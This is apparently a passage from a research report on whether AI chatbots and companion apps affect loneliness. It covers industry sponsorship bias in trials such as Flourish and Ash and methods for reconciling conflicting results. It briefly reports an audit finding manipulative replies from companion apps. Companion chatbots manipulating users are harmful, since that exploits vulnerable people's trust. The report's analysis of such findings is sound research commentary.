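- The company pays for the research. Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025), in *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, examined 23 papers on digital insomnia therapy. In six of them, the maker had given funding or sponsorship but employed none of the authors.
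- Employees help to design, run or write up the study. O'Daffer, Colt and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found this in 2 of 14 trials of the meditation app Headspace.
- An author owns part of the company, as De Freitas does with the wellness app Flourish.
- The company gives participants free access to a paid product. This was the most common tie that the Headspace trials disclosed.
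- The company controls the usage data. Half of the Headspace trials relied on the company's own records to measure how much people used the app.

Free subscriptions are probably the least worrying tie between researchers and a company, because the researchers can still choose their design and publish what they find. An employee's income, by contrast, may depend on the product's success, and a company that controls the usage data can decide which questions outsiders can study.

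### The Flourish trial

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. After a short conversation, Sunnie suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to get the app or join a waiting list for six weeks in autumn 2024. They asked students in the app group to use it at least two days a week.

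Two of the authors, Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao, work for Flourish Science, which developed the app, and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, advises the company. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest.

The table shows how much each group's average changed between the first survey and the last. The fourth column is the difference between those changes, divided by the standard deviation at the start. It is a rough calculation from the published averages, while the P values come from the researchers' analysis.

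| Outcome and range of scores | Change with the app | Change while waiting | Difference in standard deviations | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (0 to 36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | +0.26 | 0.020 |
| Mindfulness (0 to 30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | +0.25 | 0.037 |
| Resilience (6 to 30) | +0.64 | −0.31 | +0.21 | 0.036 |
| Belonging (0 to 10) | +0.47 | +0.07 | +0.19 | 0.032 |
| Loneliness (3 to 9) | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.17 | 0.040 |
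| Flourishing (8 to 56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | +0.15 | 0.030 |
| Closeness to the university (1 to 7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | +0.14 | 0.072 |
| Negative feelings (0 to 36) | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.01 | 0.933 |

These benefits are small. At week six, loneliness averaged 5.10 in the app group and 5.40 in the waiting group. That 0.3-point gap is equivalent to three in ten students changing one answer by one step, for example from "often" to "some of the time". The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

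Six of the eight results in the table are significant on their own, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain them, because an app with no effect would produce only about 0.2 significant benefits in eight tests on average. But the outcomes are related, so one source of bias could affect several of them. For example, students who knew they had the new app might have rated themselves more favourably on every questionnaire.

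The abstract makes the results look slightly better than they are. It lists closeness to the community among the significant benefits, although that result missed the usual threshold, and omits the null results for depression, anxiety and stress.

The trial is good evidence that offering the app changed students' answers, because students were randomly assigned and dropout was similar in the two groups (74% and 70% answered the last survey). It can't show that talking to Sunnie caused the change, because the app also included activities, reminders and rewards. Cachia and colleagues suspect that encouraging students to connect with other people contributed to the social benefits. They also acknowledge that comparing the app with a waiting list can't rule out the effects of expectation or of feeling supported. The last survey came at week six, so nobody knows whether the benefits lasted.

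To protect students' privacy, the researchers asked them to copy their usage totals from the app into the survey, rather than collecting records from the company. The paper reports an average of 3.49 days of use a week, but its figures for each two-week period add up to 15.9 days over six weeks, or about 2.6 days a week. This discrepancy matters for estimating how the amount of use affects outcomes.

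Cachia and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and published their data and code. Sceptical researchers can therefore rerun the analysis, which is a better safeguard than a declaration of interests.

### A study with no comparison group

*Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 users of the therapy chatbot Ash for ten weeks. Some of its authors were from Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. The users had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Their average depression score fell from 15.5 to 10.2, an effect size of −0.93, on the same questionnaire the Therabot trial used. Loneliness fell by 0.60 standard deviations.

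Those numbers are much larger than the ones from the Flourish trial, but they come from comparing users' scores with their own earlier scores. In the Therabot trial, which also recruited US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, the waiting group improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks without a chatbot. That is about 80% of the 5.3-point improvement among Ash users. The two groups may have differed, so we can't simply subtract one number from the other, but much of the Ash users' improvement could have happened without Ash.

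Hull and colleagues also included only people who had answered at least one follow-up survey. They reviewed 1,808 user records to find the 305, though some of the others didn't qualify for different reasons, such as mild symptoms. To see how much this rule could matter, suppose that 1,000 people try a chatbot and 300 answer a later survey. If those 300 improve by 5 points and the rest by 1 point, the true average improvement is:

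0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 points

Hull and colleagues write that the improvements in their study may reflect natural recovery or a placebo effect, but the paper's title states that this kind of AI "reduces depression and anxiety".

### How a tie can affect results without fraud

A company's interests can influence a study without anyone falsifying anything. The two studies show how much results depend on ordinary design decisions.

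| Decision | Flourish trial | Ash study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A waiting list | Users' own earlier scores |
| Participants | Students, most of them without clinical symptoms | Users with symptoms who answered a later survey |
| Outcomes | Mainly well-being, with symptoms as additional measures | Symptoms, loneliness and social contact |
| Last measurement | Six weeks | Ten weeks |
| Access to the data | Public | On request, without the conversations |

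Independent researchers make many of the same decisions, such as using waiting lists because they are cheap and give everyone the product eventually. But a company has a reason to prefer the more favourable option whenever two are defensible. It may compare its product with a waiting list rather than a phone call from a volunteer, or ask about mood straight after a chat but not about dinners eaten alone. It may also end a study while the product is still new to people, or never write up a disappointing pilot.

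There is some evidence that company funding affects which comparators trials use. Kakazu and colleagues knew of only three trials that compared digital insomnia therapy with in-person therapy, and no maker of a digital product had run or sponsored any of them. A company has little to gain from such a trial if its product already beats a waiting list.

A company can also influence a field by choosing whom to support. Suppose five teams always use waiting lists and find a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, while five others use active comparators and find 0.1. The average of their ten trials is 0.25. If a company then pays each of the first five teams to run one more trial, the average becomes:

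(10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1) / 15 = 0.30

The average has risen even though no researcher changed a method or hid a result.

### Do company-linked trials find larger benefits?

Across medicine, trials with more company involvement tend to report more favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding. But companies may fund a trial alone when they are already confident in a treatment, and the comparison doesn't include trials with no industry funding.

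The largest comparison of developer-linked and independent trials of digital health tools is *Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions*, which covers 229 trials in nutrition, maternal health, mental health and sleep. Developers were directly involved in 73% of them. The odds of a significant result were 1.23 times as high in those trials as in independent ones (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.31). If half of independent trials found a significant result, about 55% of developer-linked trials would.

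That interval is too narrow to take at face value. With about 167 developer-linked trials and 62 independent ones, the smallest possible standard error for the logarithm of the odds ratio is:

√(4/167 + 4/62) = 0.30

An odds ratio of 1.23 would then have a confidence interval from about 0.69 to 2.20. The researchers weighted trials by sample size, which may have counted each participant as separate evidence about sponsorship. But how much we can learn about sponsorship depends on the number of trials, so these data are also consistent with no effect.

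Two reviews of single treatments found no clear difference in benefit, but neither can rule one out. Twomey, O'Reilly and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of a tailored, integrative Internet intervention (deprexis) for depression*, pooled 12 trials of deprexis, an online depression programme. The benefit was 0.57 standard deviations in the five trials with a developer among the authors and 0.45 in the other seven. They concluded there was "no developer-bias", but the difference of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.37. The developer-linked trials also more often included clinician support, which could explain some of the difference. The review has authors from Gaia, which makes deprexis.

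Kakazu and colleagues found no significant link between sponsorship and the benefit of digital insomnia therapy, but they compared only 12 sponsored results with 16 others. The effects varied so widely that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.8 standard deviations or larger. The review also left out trials of Sleepio, a well-known product, because most of them used a different questionnaire. Many of those trials have authors employed by Sleepio's maker.

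The same review did find a difference in study quality. Only 6 of the 12 sponsored comparisons described their dropout and kept it to an acceptable level, compared with 15 of the other 16. Dropout can create a false benefit if people leave because a product isn't helping them, as the pooled app trials showed.

It isn't clear whether any meta-analysis of chatbots has tested for a sponsorship effect, and one that did would probably have too few trials. Suppose a meta-analysis compared seven company-linked trials with eight independent ones, each with 50 people per group. If the true effects vary as much as they seemed to in Huang and colleagues' review of chatbots for depression, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.63 standard deviations. That is larger than the average benefit in any of the four chatbot reviews.

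Counting company ties would also miss some conflicts of interest. The Dartmouth team that tested Therabot had built it, and academic inventors can want a product to succeed as much as its shareholders do.

### What social media research suggests

Social media researchers have depended on companies in the same way for longer. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or written a paper with one of their employees.

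They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules appeared to cover.

Under this broad definition, someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher on an unrelated subject has a tie, and one such author is enough to mark a paper. Only 21% of individual authors had a tie, but a paper by four authors whose ties were independent would have a 61% chance (1 − 0.79⁴) of including at least one author with a tie.

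On the other hand, the researchers relied on public records, which miss a lot of funding. When they checked editors' CVs, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They estimate that 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is less certain because most reviewers are anonymous, and the estimate relies on 82 who allowed journals to name them.

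Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that ties to companies were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. In mental health research, ties were about as common as in the field overall. Companies may steer researchers towards some subjects, or they may support people who already study them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether tied papers reached conclusions that companies would like.

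If research on AI companions developed the same way, we might learn a great deal about which users become dependent but little about which designs cause dependence. Even if every study were sound, the literature as a whole would still draw attention away from products and towards users. This is conjecture, because no one seems to have surveyed company ties in companion research.

### Unwelcome findings from companies

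Companies do publish results that make their products look bad. OpenAI staff co-wrote the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which heavier ChatGPT users had worse outcomes. OpenAI also published estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. In the 229 digital health trials, the odds of preregistration were about two and a half times as high when developers took part.

These examples show that a company tie doesn't guarantee a favourable result. They can't show how often companies hold back unfavourable results, because outsiders see only the published studies. The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether people were better or worse off for using one, which is the most awkward question for the company. There is no evidence that OpenAI left out such a group to avoid that question, and the design suited the trial's aim of comparing voice with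 text.

A financial interest can also favour findings of harm. In the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, Flourish was the only app without manipulative replies. Someone with shares in a wellness app could benefit if companion apps look bad. This isn't a reason to reject the audit, which found large differences and which an independent team could easily repeat, because anyone can download the apps.

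### What companies' usage data can show

Surveys depend on people remembering how they used a chatbot, whereas companies have records of the conversations themselves. In a 2025 study with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. This scale let the researchers find the small group of heavy users who often had emotional conversations, which would be hard to do with a survey of ordinary size.

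Anthropic's 2025 study of its assistant Claude, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. People's language tended to become slightly more positive by the end of these conversations.

The same share of emotional conversations can reflect very different numbers of people. If everyone has 100 conversations and 3% of all conversations are emotional, every user might have three emotional ones, or 3% of users might have only emotional ones. The second case would be much more concerning.

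Neither study could establish whether the chatbot made people more or less lonely, because chat logs don't show what users would have done without it or how they felt the next morning. More positive language at the end of a conversation is at best a sign of momentary relief, and people who feel worse may stop typing. Outsiders also can't check how accurately the classifiers labelled the conversations, because only the company can see them.

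### Remedies and their limits

Independent analysis, the simplest remedy, can't repair a weak design. In the study of highly cited clinical trials, results favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials that only industry staff had analysed and 87% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The Ash study's flaw was its lack of a comparison group, so an independent analyst would have found the same improvement among users. Independent researchers need a say in choosing the comparator and outcomes before a trial begins.

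Preregistration makes changed outcome measures and unpublished trials easier to spot, but it can't fix a weak design. Only 5 of the 14 Headspace trials were preregistered.

Outside researchers can get usage data through an agreement with a company or through a legal right. An agreement is more useful if it covers everyone who started using the product, including those who soon quit, and lets researchers publish without the company's approval. The company can still choose its partners and end the agreement. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal route to data from very large online platforms and search engines. How much the law helps with chatbots depends on whether regulators place them in those categories.

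Researchers can also avoid relying on the company by using a downloadable model, as Kirk and colleagues did, or a browser extension, as Zhao and colleagues did. Users can also donate their conversations, as some did in the Character.AI survey. A company's records cover all its users but usually lack a measure of loneliness. Donated records can include one, but the donors may not be typical users. A company could get both advantages by inviting a random sample of users to complete independent surveys and, with their consent, linking the answers to their usage.

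Replication without the company's involvement is the strongest check, and the Flourish trial would be a good candidate. An independent team could compare the full app with a version that has the same activities and reminders but no chatbot. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations in loneliness, the team would need about 540 students per group, or about 280 if starting and final scores correlated at 0.7. Even these numbers may be too low, because the difference between two versions of the app would probably be smaller than the difference between the app and a waiting list.

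## How to combine results that differ

Even if an independent team repeated the Flourish trial and confirmed its benefit, that finding would still need to be reconciled with a French trial in which loneliness rose. Averaging the two results would hide the disagreement without explaining it. A better approach is to check which results actually conflict, then look for what could explain those conflicts.

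### Sorting findings before averaging them

The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each finding by its user, product, dose, comparator, outcome and time.
2. Set aside comparisons that answer different questions.
3. Convert the remaining results to the same scale and ask whether chance could explain the differences.
4. If it can't, list the parts that still differ and treat each one as a possible explanation.

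Findings need to be described carefully because a study's labels can mislead. In the Guangzhou survey, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, the "nonusers" included people who used AI only for tasks such as finding information or writing. The survey therefore compared people who used AI for companionship with everyone who didn't, rather than with people who didn't use AI at all.

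Research on social media shows why it matters which question a study addresses. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that social media is harming young people, but treats whether it explains trends in adolescent mental health across countries as a separate question. Someone could accept that social media harms individual users but doubt that it explains the trends. Another chapter, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), notes that professional science organisations have reached different conclusions about social media and adolescents.

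The table applies the first step to the main studies of chatbots and loneliness.

| Study | User | Product and dose | Comparator | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Volunteers | Companion, 15 minutes a day | Same people before each chat | Straight after a chat | Less lonely |
| Cachia and colleagues | US students | Flourish, at least two days a week | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Less lonely |
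| Fréget and colleagues | French adults | AI tool of their choice, daily | Carrying on as usual | 28 days | Lonelier |
| UBC | New students | Supportive chatbot, daily | Journal | 2 weeks | No clear difference |
| UBC | New students | Supportive chatbot, daily | Texting a fellow student | 2 weeks | Lonelier |
| Guingrich and Graziano | People who hadn't sought a companion | Replika, 10 minutes a day | Word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
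| Fang and colleagues | Adults, mostly new to companions | ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes a day | Other versions of ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Warm chatbot, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Colder version | 4 weeks | No clear difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Daily ChatGPT users | 14 days without AI | 1 day without AI | During the 2 weeks | Less lonely |
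| Folk and Dunn | Adults in four countries | Any chatbot, as much as they chose | Equally lonely people who used chatbots less | 4 months later | Lonelier on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users | As much as they chose | Less involved users | About a year | Lower well-being |

The second step removes most of the apparent conflict. De Freitas et al. measured relief straight after a chat. Fang et al. and Kirk et al. compared versions of a chatbot, and Zhao et al. studied what happens when people stop using one. The two surveys followed people who chose how much to use a chatbot. None of these results can contradict a trial that tests the effect of starting regular conversations, although they may help explain its results.

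That leaves four trials in which researchers randomly assigned people to use a chatbot regularly and measured loneliness two to six weeks later. Only the Flourish trial and the French trial compared chatbot use with no assigned activity, and they found opposite effects.

Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The Flourish app lowered loneliness by roughly 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.33). Even if the French effect were barely above zero, chance would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time. The trials also differed in their users, products and doses. Flourish encouraged students to connect with other people, while the French participants had personal conversations with an AI every day. With only two trials, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

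The Canadian student trial and the Replika trial don't settle the question either. Both used an active comparator, and each had a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations without adjusting for starting scores. Their results are consistent with anything from a small harm to a benefit as large as the one from Flourish.

### How one chatbot can have opposite average effects

A difference in users could be enough to reverse a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations in isolated people and lowers it by 0.10 in everyone else. Two teams run flawless trials of it, but they recruit different shares of isolated people:

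20% isolated: 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.04

70% isolated: 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × (−0.10) = +0.11

One team finds a small benefit and the other a harm because their trials include different shares of isolated people, even though the chatbot affects each kind of person in the same way in both. The average effect changes sign when a third of the participants are isolated.

The team with few isolated participants would probably report no effect, because it would need about 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of −0.04. The other team would need about 1,300 per group for the same chance of detecting +0.11. Readers would then see one study that found no effect and one that found harm, and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot helps nobody.

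### Reweighting a trial to match other people

If researchers report the effect for each kind of user, others can estimate the average in a different population. Suppose a local council wants to offer the chatbot to a group of residents, half of whom are isolated, but only 20% of the trial's participants were. Reweighting counts each isolated participant 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 times and each of the others 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 times. The estimate for the residents is:

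0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = +0.05

A chatbot that slightly helped the trial's participants would make these residents lonelier on average. However, the estimate is sound only if:

- the trial included some people of every kind found among the residents
- researchers measured every characteristic that changes the effect and is more common in one population than the other
- isolated people who volunteer for trials respond like isolated people who don't
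- the residents would use the same product, in the same amounts, in place of the same alternatives

Volunteering is the hardest of these to check because the trial has no data on isolated people who ignored the advertisement. Someone who signs up for a month of daily chats may be isolated but outgoing.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it relies more heavily on a few participants. In this example, 1,000 weighted participants provide about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. If only 2% of the participants were isolated, each of them would count 25 times, and the 1,000 would provide only as much information as about 78.

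Trial results may not apply to people unlike the participants, as a cancer study described in ecancer's *New AI platform identifies which patients are likely to benefit most* shows. Researchers emulated 11 landmark trials using the health records of ordinary patients. Patients at low or medium risk gained about as much from treatment as the trials' participants had, but patients at high risk did not. Results from chatbot trials may likewise not apply to the people those trials tend to exclude, such as those who are suicidal or psychotic. Weighting can't solve this when a group is missing entirely, so a trial of Canadian first-year students can't be reweighted to estimate effects on housebound 80-year-olds.

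### Estimating what changes the effect

Reweighting requires knowing which characteristics matter. Researchers have three main ways to find out.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-regression | Each study's average effect, its precision and its features | How the average effect changes with each feature, and how much variation is left |
| Pooling individual participants' data | Every participant's starting characteristics, assigned group and final score | How the effect differs between kinds of people within the same trial |
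| Machine learning | The same individual data, with many characteristics | A predicted effect for each person |

Meta-regression fits a line through the results of different studies. In the example of the two teams, the line is:

average effect = −0.10 + 0.30 × share of isolated participants

Setting the share of isolated participants to 0 gives the true effect for sociable people, −0.10, and setting it to 1 gives the true effect for isolated people, +0.20. But a line fits any two points exactly, so the fit doesn't show why the two results differ. If the study with more isolated participants had also compared the chatbot with a journal, while the other used a waiting list, the difference in comparators would explain the results equally well.

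A common rule of thumb is to have about ten studies per feature, so the four comparable trials in the table are too few for even one. Even with many studies, a pattern across trials may not hold across people, as the pooled trials of depression chatbots showed.

Individual data avoid that danger, because researchers can compare isolated and sociable people who took part in the same trial. Suppose three trials, each with equal numbers of both, estimate how much worse the chatbot's effect is for isolated people:

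| Participants | Difference in effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.74 |
| 700 | 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| 250 | 0.35 | −0.15 to 0.85 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Weighting each by its number of participants gives:

(400 × 0.35 + 700 × 0.20 + 250 × 0.35) / 1,350 = 0.27

The confidence interval for this average runs from 0.06 to 0.49, so together the trials do detect a difference. Researchers must calculate the difference within each trial before averaging. If they pooled all 1,350 people without regard to trial, differences between the trials would affect the result.

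Pooling data depends on teams sharing it, as Cachia and colleagues did for Flourish, and on compatible measures. Measures may be incompatible if, for example, one team defines isolation as living alone and another as having few close friends. Pooling also can't separate the effects of features that everyone in a trial shares. Three trials that each tested a different product provide only three data points about products, however many people took part.

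Machine learning can search many participant characteristics at once for differences in the chatbot's effect, including combinations that nobody thought to test. One approach repeatedly splits participants into the groups whose effects seem to differ most. The search will also find differences that arose by chance, so researchers choose the groups using half of the participants and estimate the effects in the other half.

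Each yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of possible subgroups. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019) pointed out that 10 such characteristics define more than 1,000 subgroups, and 20 define more than a million. If the 12,365 participants in the French trial were spread evenly over 1,024 subgroups, each would contain about 12 people, or six per condition. An effect estimated from so few people has a margin of error of about 1.1 standard deviations, far larger than any plausible effect on loneliness.

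The same speaker suggested grouping people by their risk of a bad outcome. For a chatbot trial, researchers could use each person's age, living situation and starting loneliness to predict how lonely they would be without the chatbot. They would then test whether the chatbot's effect differs between people with high and low predicted loneliness. This replaces ten moderators with one, but it would miss any characteristic that changes the chatbot's effect and is unrelated to loneliness.

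Jaki, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Individual Treatment Effects* that predicting a treatment's effect for each patient could transform medicine. Researchers can't observe the effect on an individual, so they can check such predictions only for groups. If the predictions are accurate, people in a new trial who are predicted to benefit should do better with the chatbot than without it, and the difference should be larger than for other participants. A model trained on a single trial also has no information about other products or comparators.

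### Explanations chosen after seeing the results

With enough features to choose from, some explanation will fit any set of results. Suppose two trials found a benefit and two didn't. A yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with the results, such as whether the trial took place in winter, has a one-in-eight chance of splitting the four trials in exactly that way. Someone who considers ten unrelated features will find at least one perfect match with a probability of:

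1 − (7/8)^10 = 74%

For example, the Canadian student trial was preregistered (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*), but the explanations for its result came afterwards. They include Li's idea that people need to give support, and De Freitas's points about the students' earlier meeting and the chatbot's possible lack of memory. All are plausible, but we can't tell from the trial which of them is correct.

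An explanation of why results differ is more useful if it makes a prediction that can be tested. For example, if the chatbot failed to reduce loneliness because it had no memory, giving a chatbot memory should help. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made no detectable difference to social health.

To choose between rival explanations, researchers need a test for which the explanations predict different results. Suppose that, of the teams that found −0.04 and +0.11, the one with few isolated participants compared the chatbot with a waiting list and the other compared it with a journal. Either the participants or the comparison could explain why the results differ. A new trial could recruit both isolated and non-isolated people and randomly assign them to the chatbot, a waiting list or a journal. The table shows the effect on loneliness that each explanation predicts for the chatbot.

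| Participants and comparator | If isolation explains the difference | If the comparator explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated people, waiting list | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Isolated people, journal | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| Other people, waiting list | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Other people, journal | −0.10 | +0.11 |

Both explanations fit the original studies perfectly, but they predict different results in every row of the table for the new trial. With about 700 people in each of the three conditions, half of them isolated, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting either pattern. The researchers should publish the table before they collect any data, and say which results would make them abandon each explanation. If a new trial isn't possible, they can develop the explanation on one part of the existing data and test it on a part they haven't examined.

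### Designs that separate the explanations

A factorial trial varies several things at once and includes their combinations. *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (Furukawa et al., 2025) used this design to test a therapy app with 3,936 adults in Japan who had mild symptoms, randomly assigning them to 12 groups. Nine groups learned one or two skills. Of the three comparison groups, one waited, one read health information, and one only filled in a depression questionnaire each week.

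After six weeks, people who learned problem solving were 0.52 standard deviations less depressed than those who waited, but only 0.16 less than those who filled in the questionnaire. The product, users and timing were the same, so the choice of comparator accounts for the gap. The benefit for depression was smallest when compared with the questionnaire, but the benefits for anxiety, insomnia and well-being were smallest when compared with the health information.

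Combining the results showed something that would not have been visible in separate trials. This table gives the effects on depression compared with waiting for treatment. Behavioural activation means doing more pleasant activities.

| | No behavioural activation | Behavioural activation |
|---|---|---|
| No problem solving | 0 | −0.65 |
| Problem solving | −0.52 | −0.67 |

Problem solving had an effect of −0.52 by itself, but adding it to behavioural activation changed the result by only −0.02. The average of the two, −0.27, is the overall effect the researchers reported for problem solving. If one team had tested problem solving alone and another had added it to an existing programme, their results would have seemed to conflict.

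Researchers can't randomly assign people to be isolated, but they can recruit different kinds of users and randomly assign products within each group. Technology Networks' *Effectiveness of a CBT App in Preventing Depression in High-Risk Youth* describes a European project that did this with 3,700 young people. About 1,200 had emotional habits that raise the risk of depression, such as worry and overthinking, and 2,500 did not. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to one of the same three apps and followed up after 3 and 12 months. A similar trial could randomly assign isolated and sociable people to an AI companion, a general-purpose assistant, a weekly call from a volunteer, or nothing.

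Researchers need to randomly assign the amount of use too, even within a large trial. *Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms* examined how much people used the app in one group of the Japanese trial, and treated this as an observational study. In social media research, *Social media detox and youth mental health* offered young adults an optional week off, so those who took it may have differed from those who didn't. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to deactivate their accounts. Zhao and colleagues cite findings from such experiments that time away from social media can increase offline social activity and improve well-being, and they used the same design for ChatGPT.

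Longer follow-up can change the answer. In the Japanese trial, the benefit of skills training looked smaller when compared with the questionnaire than with health information after six weeks, but not after 26. By then, people who had learned two skills were also slightly less depressed (by 0.08 standard deviations) than those who had learned one. Chatbot trials could all measure the same outcomes, such as loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence, after one, six and twelve months. Keeping people in the trials would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their Character.AI users within about a year, although 97% of participants in the Japanese trial answered the six-week survey.

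Researchers who disagree can also design a study together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) traces the practice to two teams whose separate experiments had produced very different results. It names COGITATE as the largest such project now under way.

A dispute about money and happiness shows what researchers can gain from working this way. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), with Barbara Mellers as facilitator and co-author. Before looking for the plateau, they specified that it should appear at an income of $100,000.

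The plateau in happiness appeared only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope relating happiness to the logarithm of income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. The earlier study had overstated the plateau because its yes-or-no questions couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked only at averages. The conflict therefore came from the choice of outcome measure and from differences between people, two of the explanations proposed for why chatbot studies disagree.

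The collaboration didn't settle everything. The researchers hadn't expected to find that happiness rises faster with income among the happiest people, so that result needs testing on new data. The data they used can't show whether money causes happiness. Deaton also did not take part.

De Freitas and the Canadian researchers could try something similar for companions. They might give students either a chatbot with memory or a human partner they had never met, and measure loneliness right after each conversation and again weeks later. If the human partner still did better after several weeks, the earlier meeting and the missing memory could not fully explain the human partner's advantage. If the two did equally well in a study with enough students to rule out a meaningful difference, Li would have to explain why giving support to another person had no effect.
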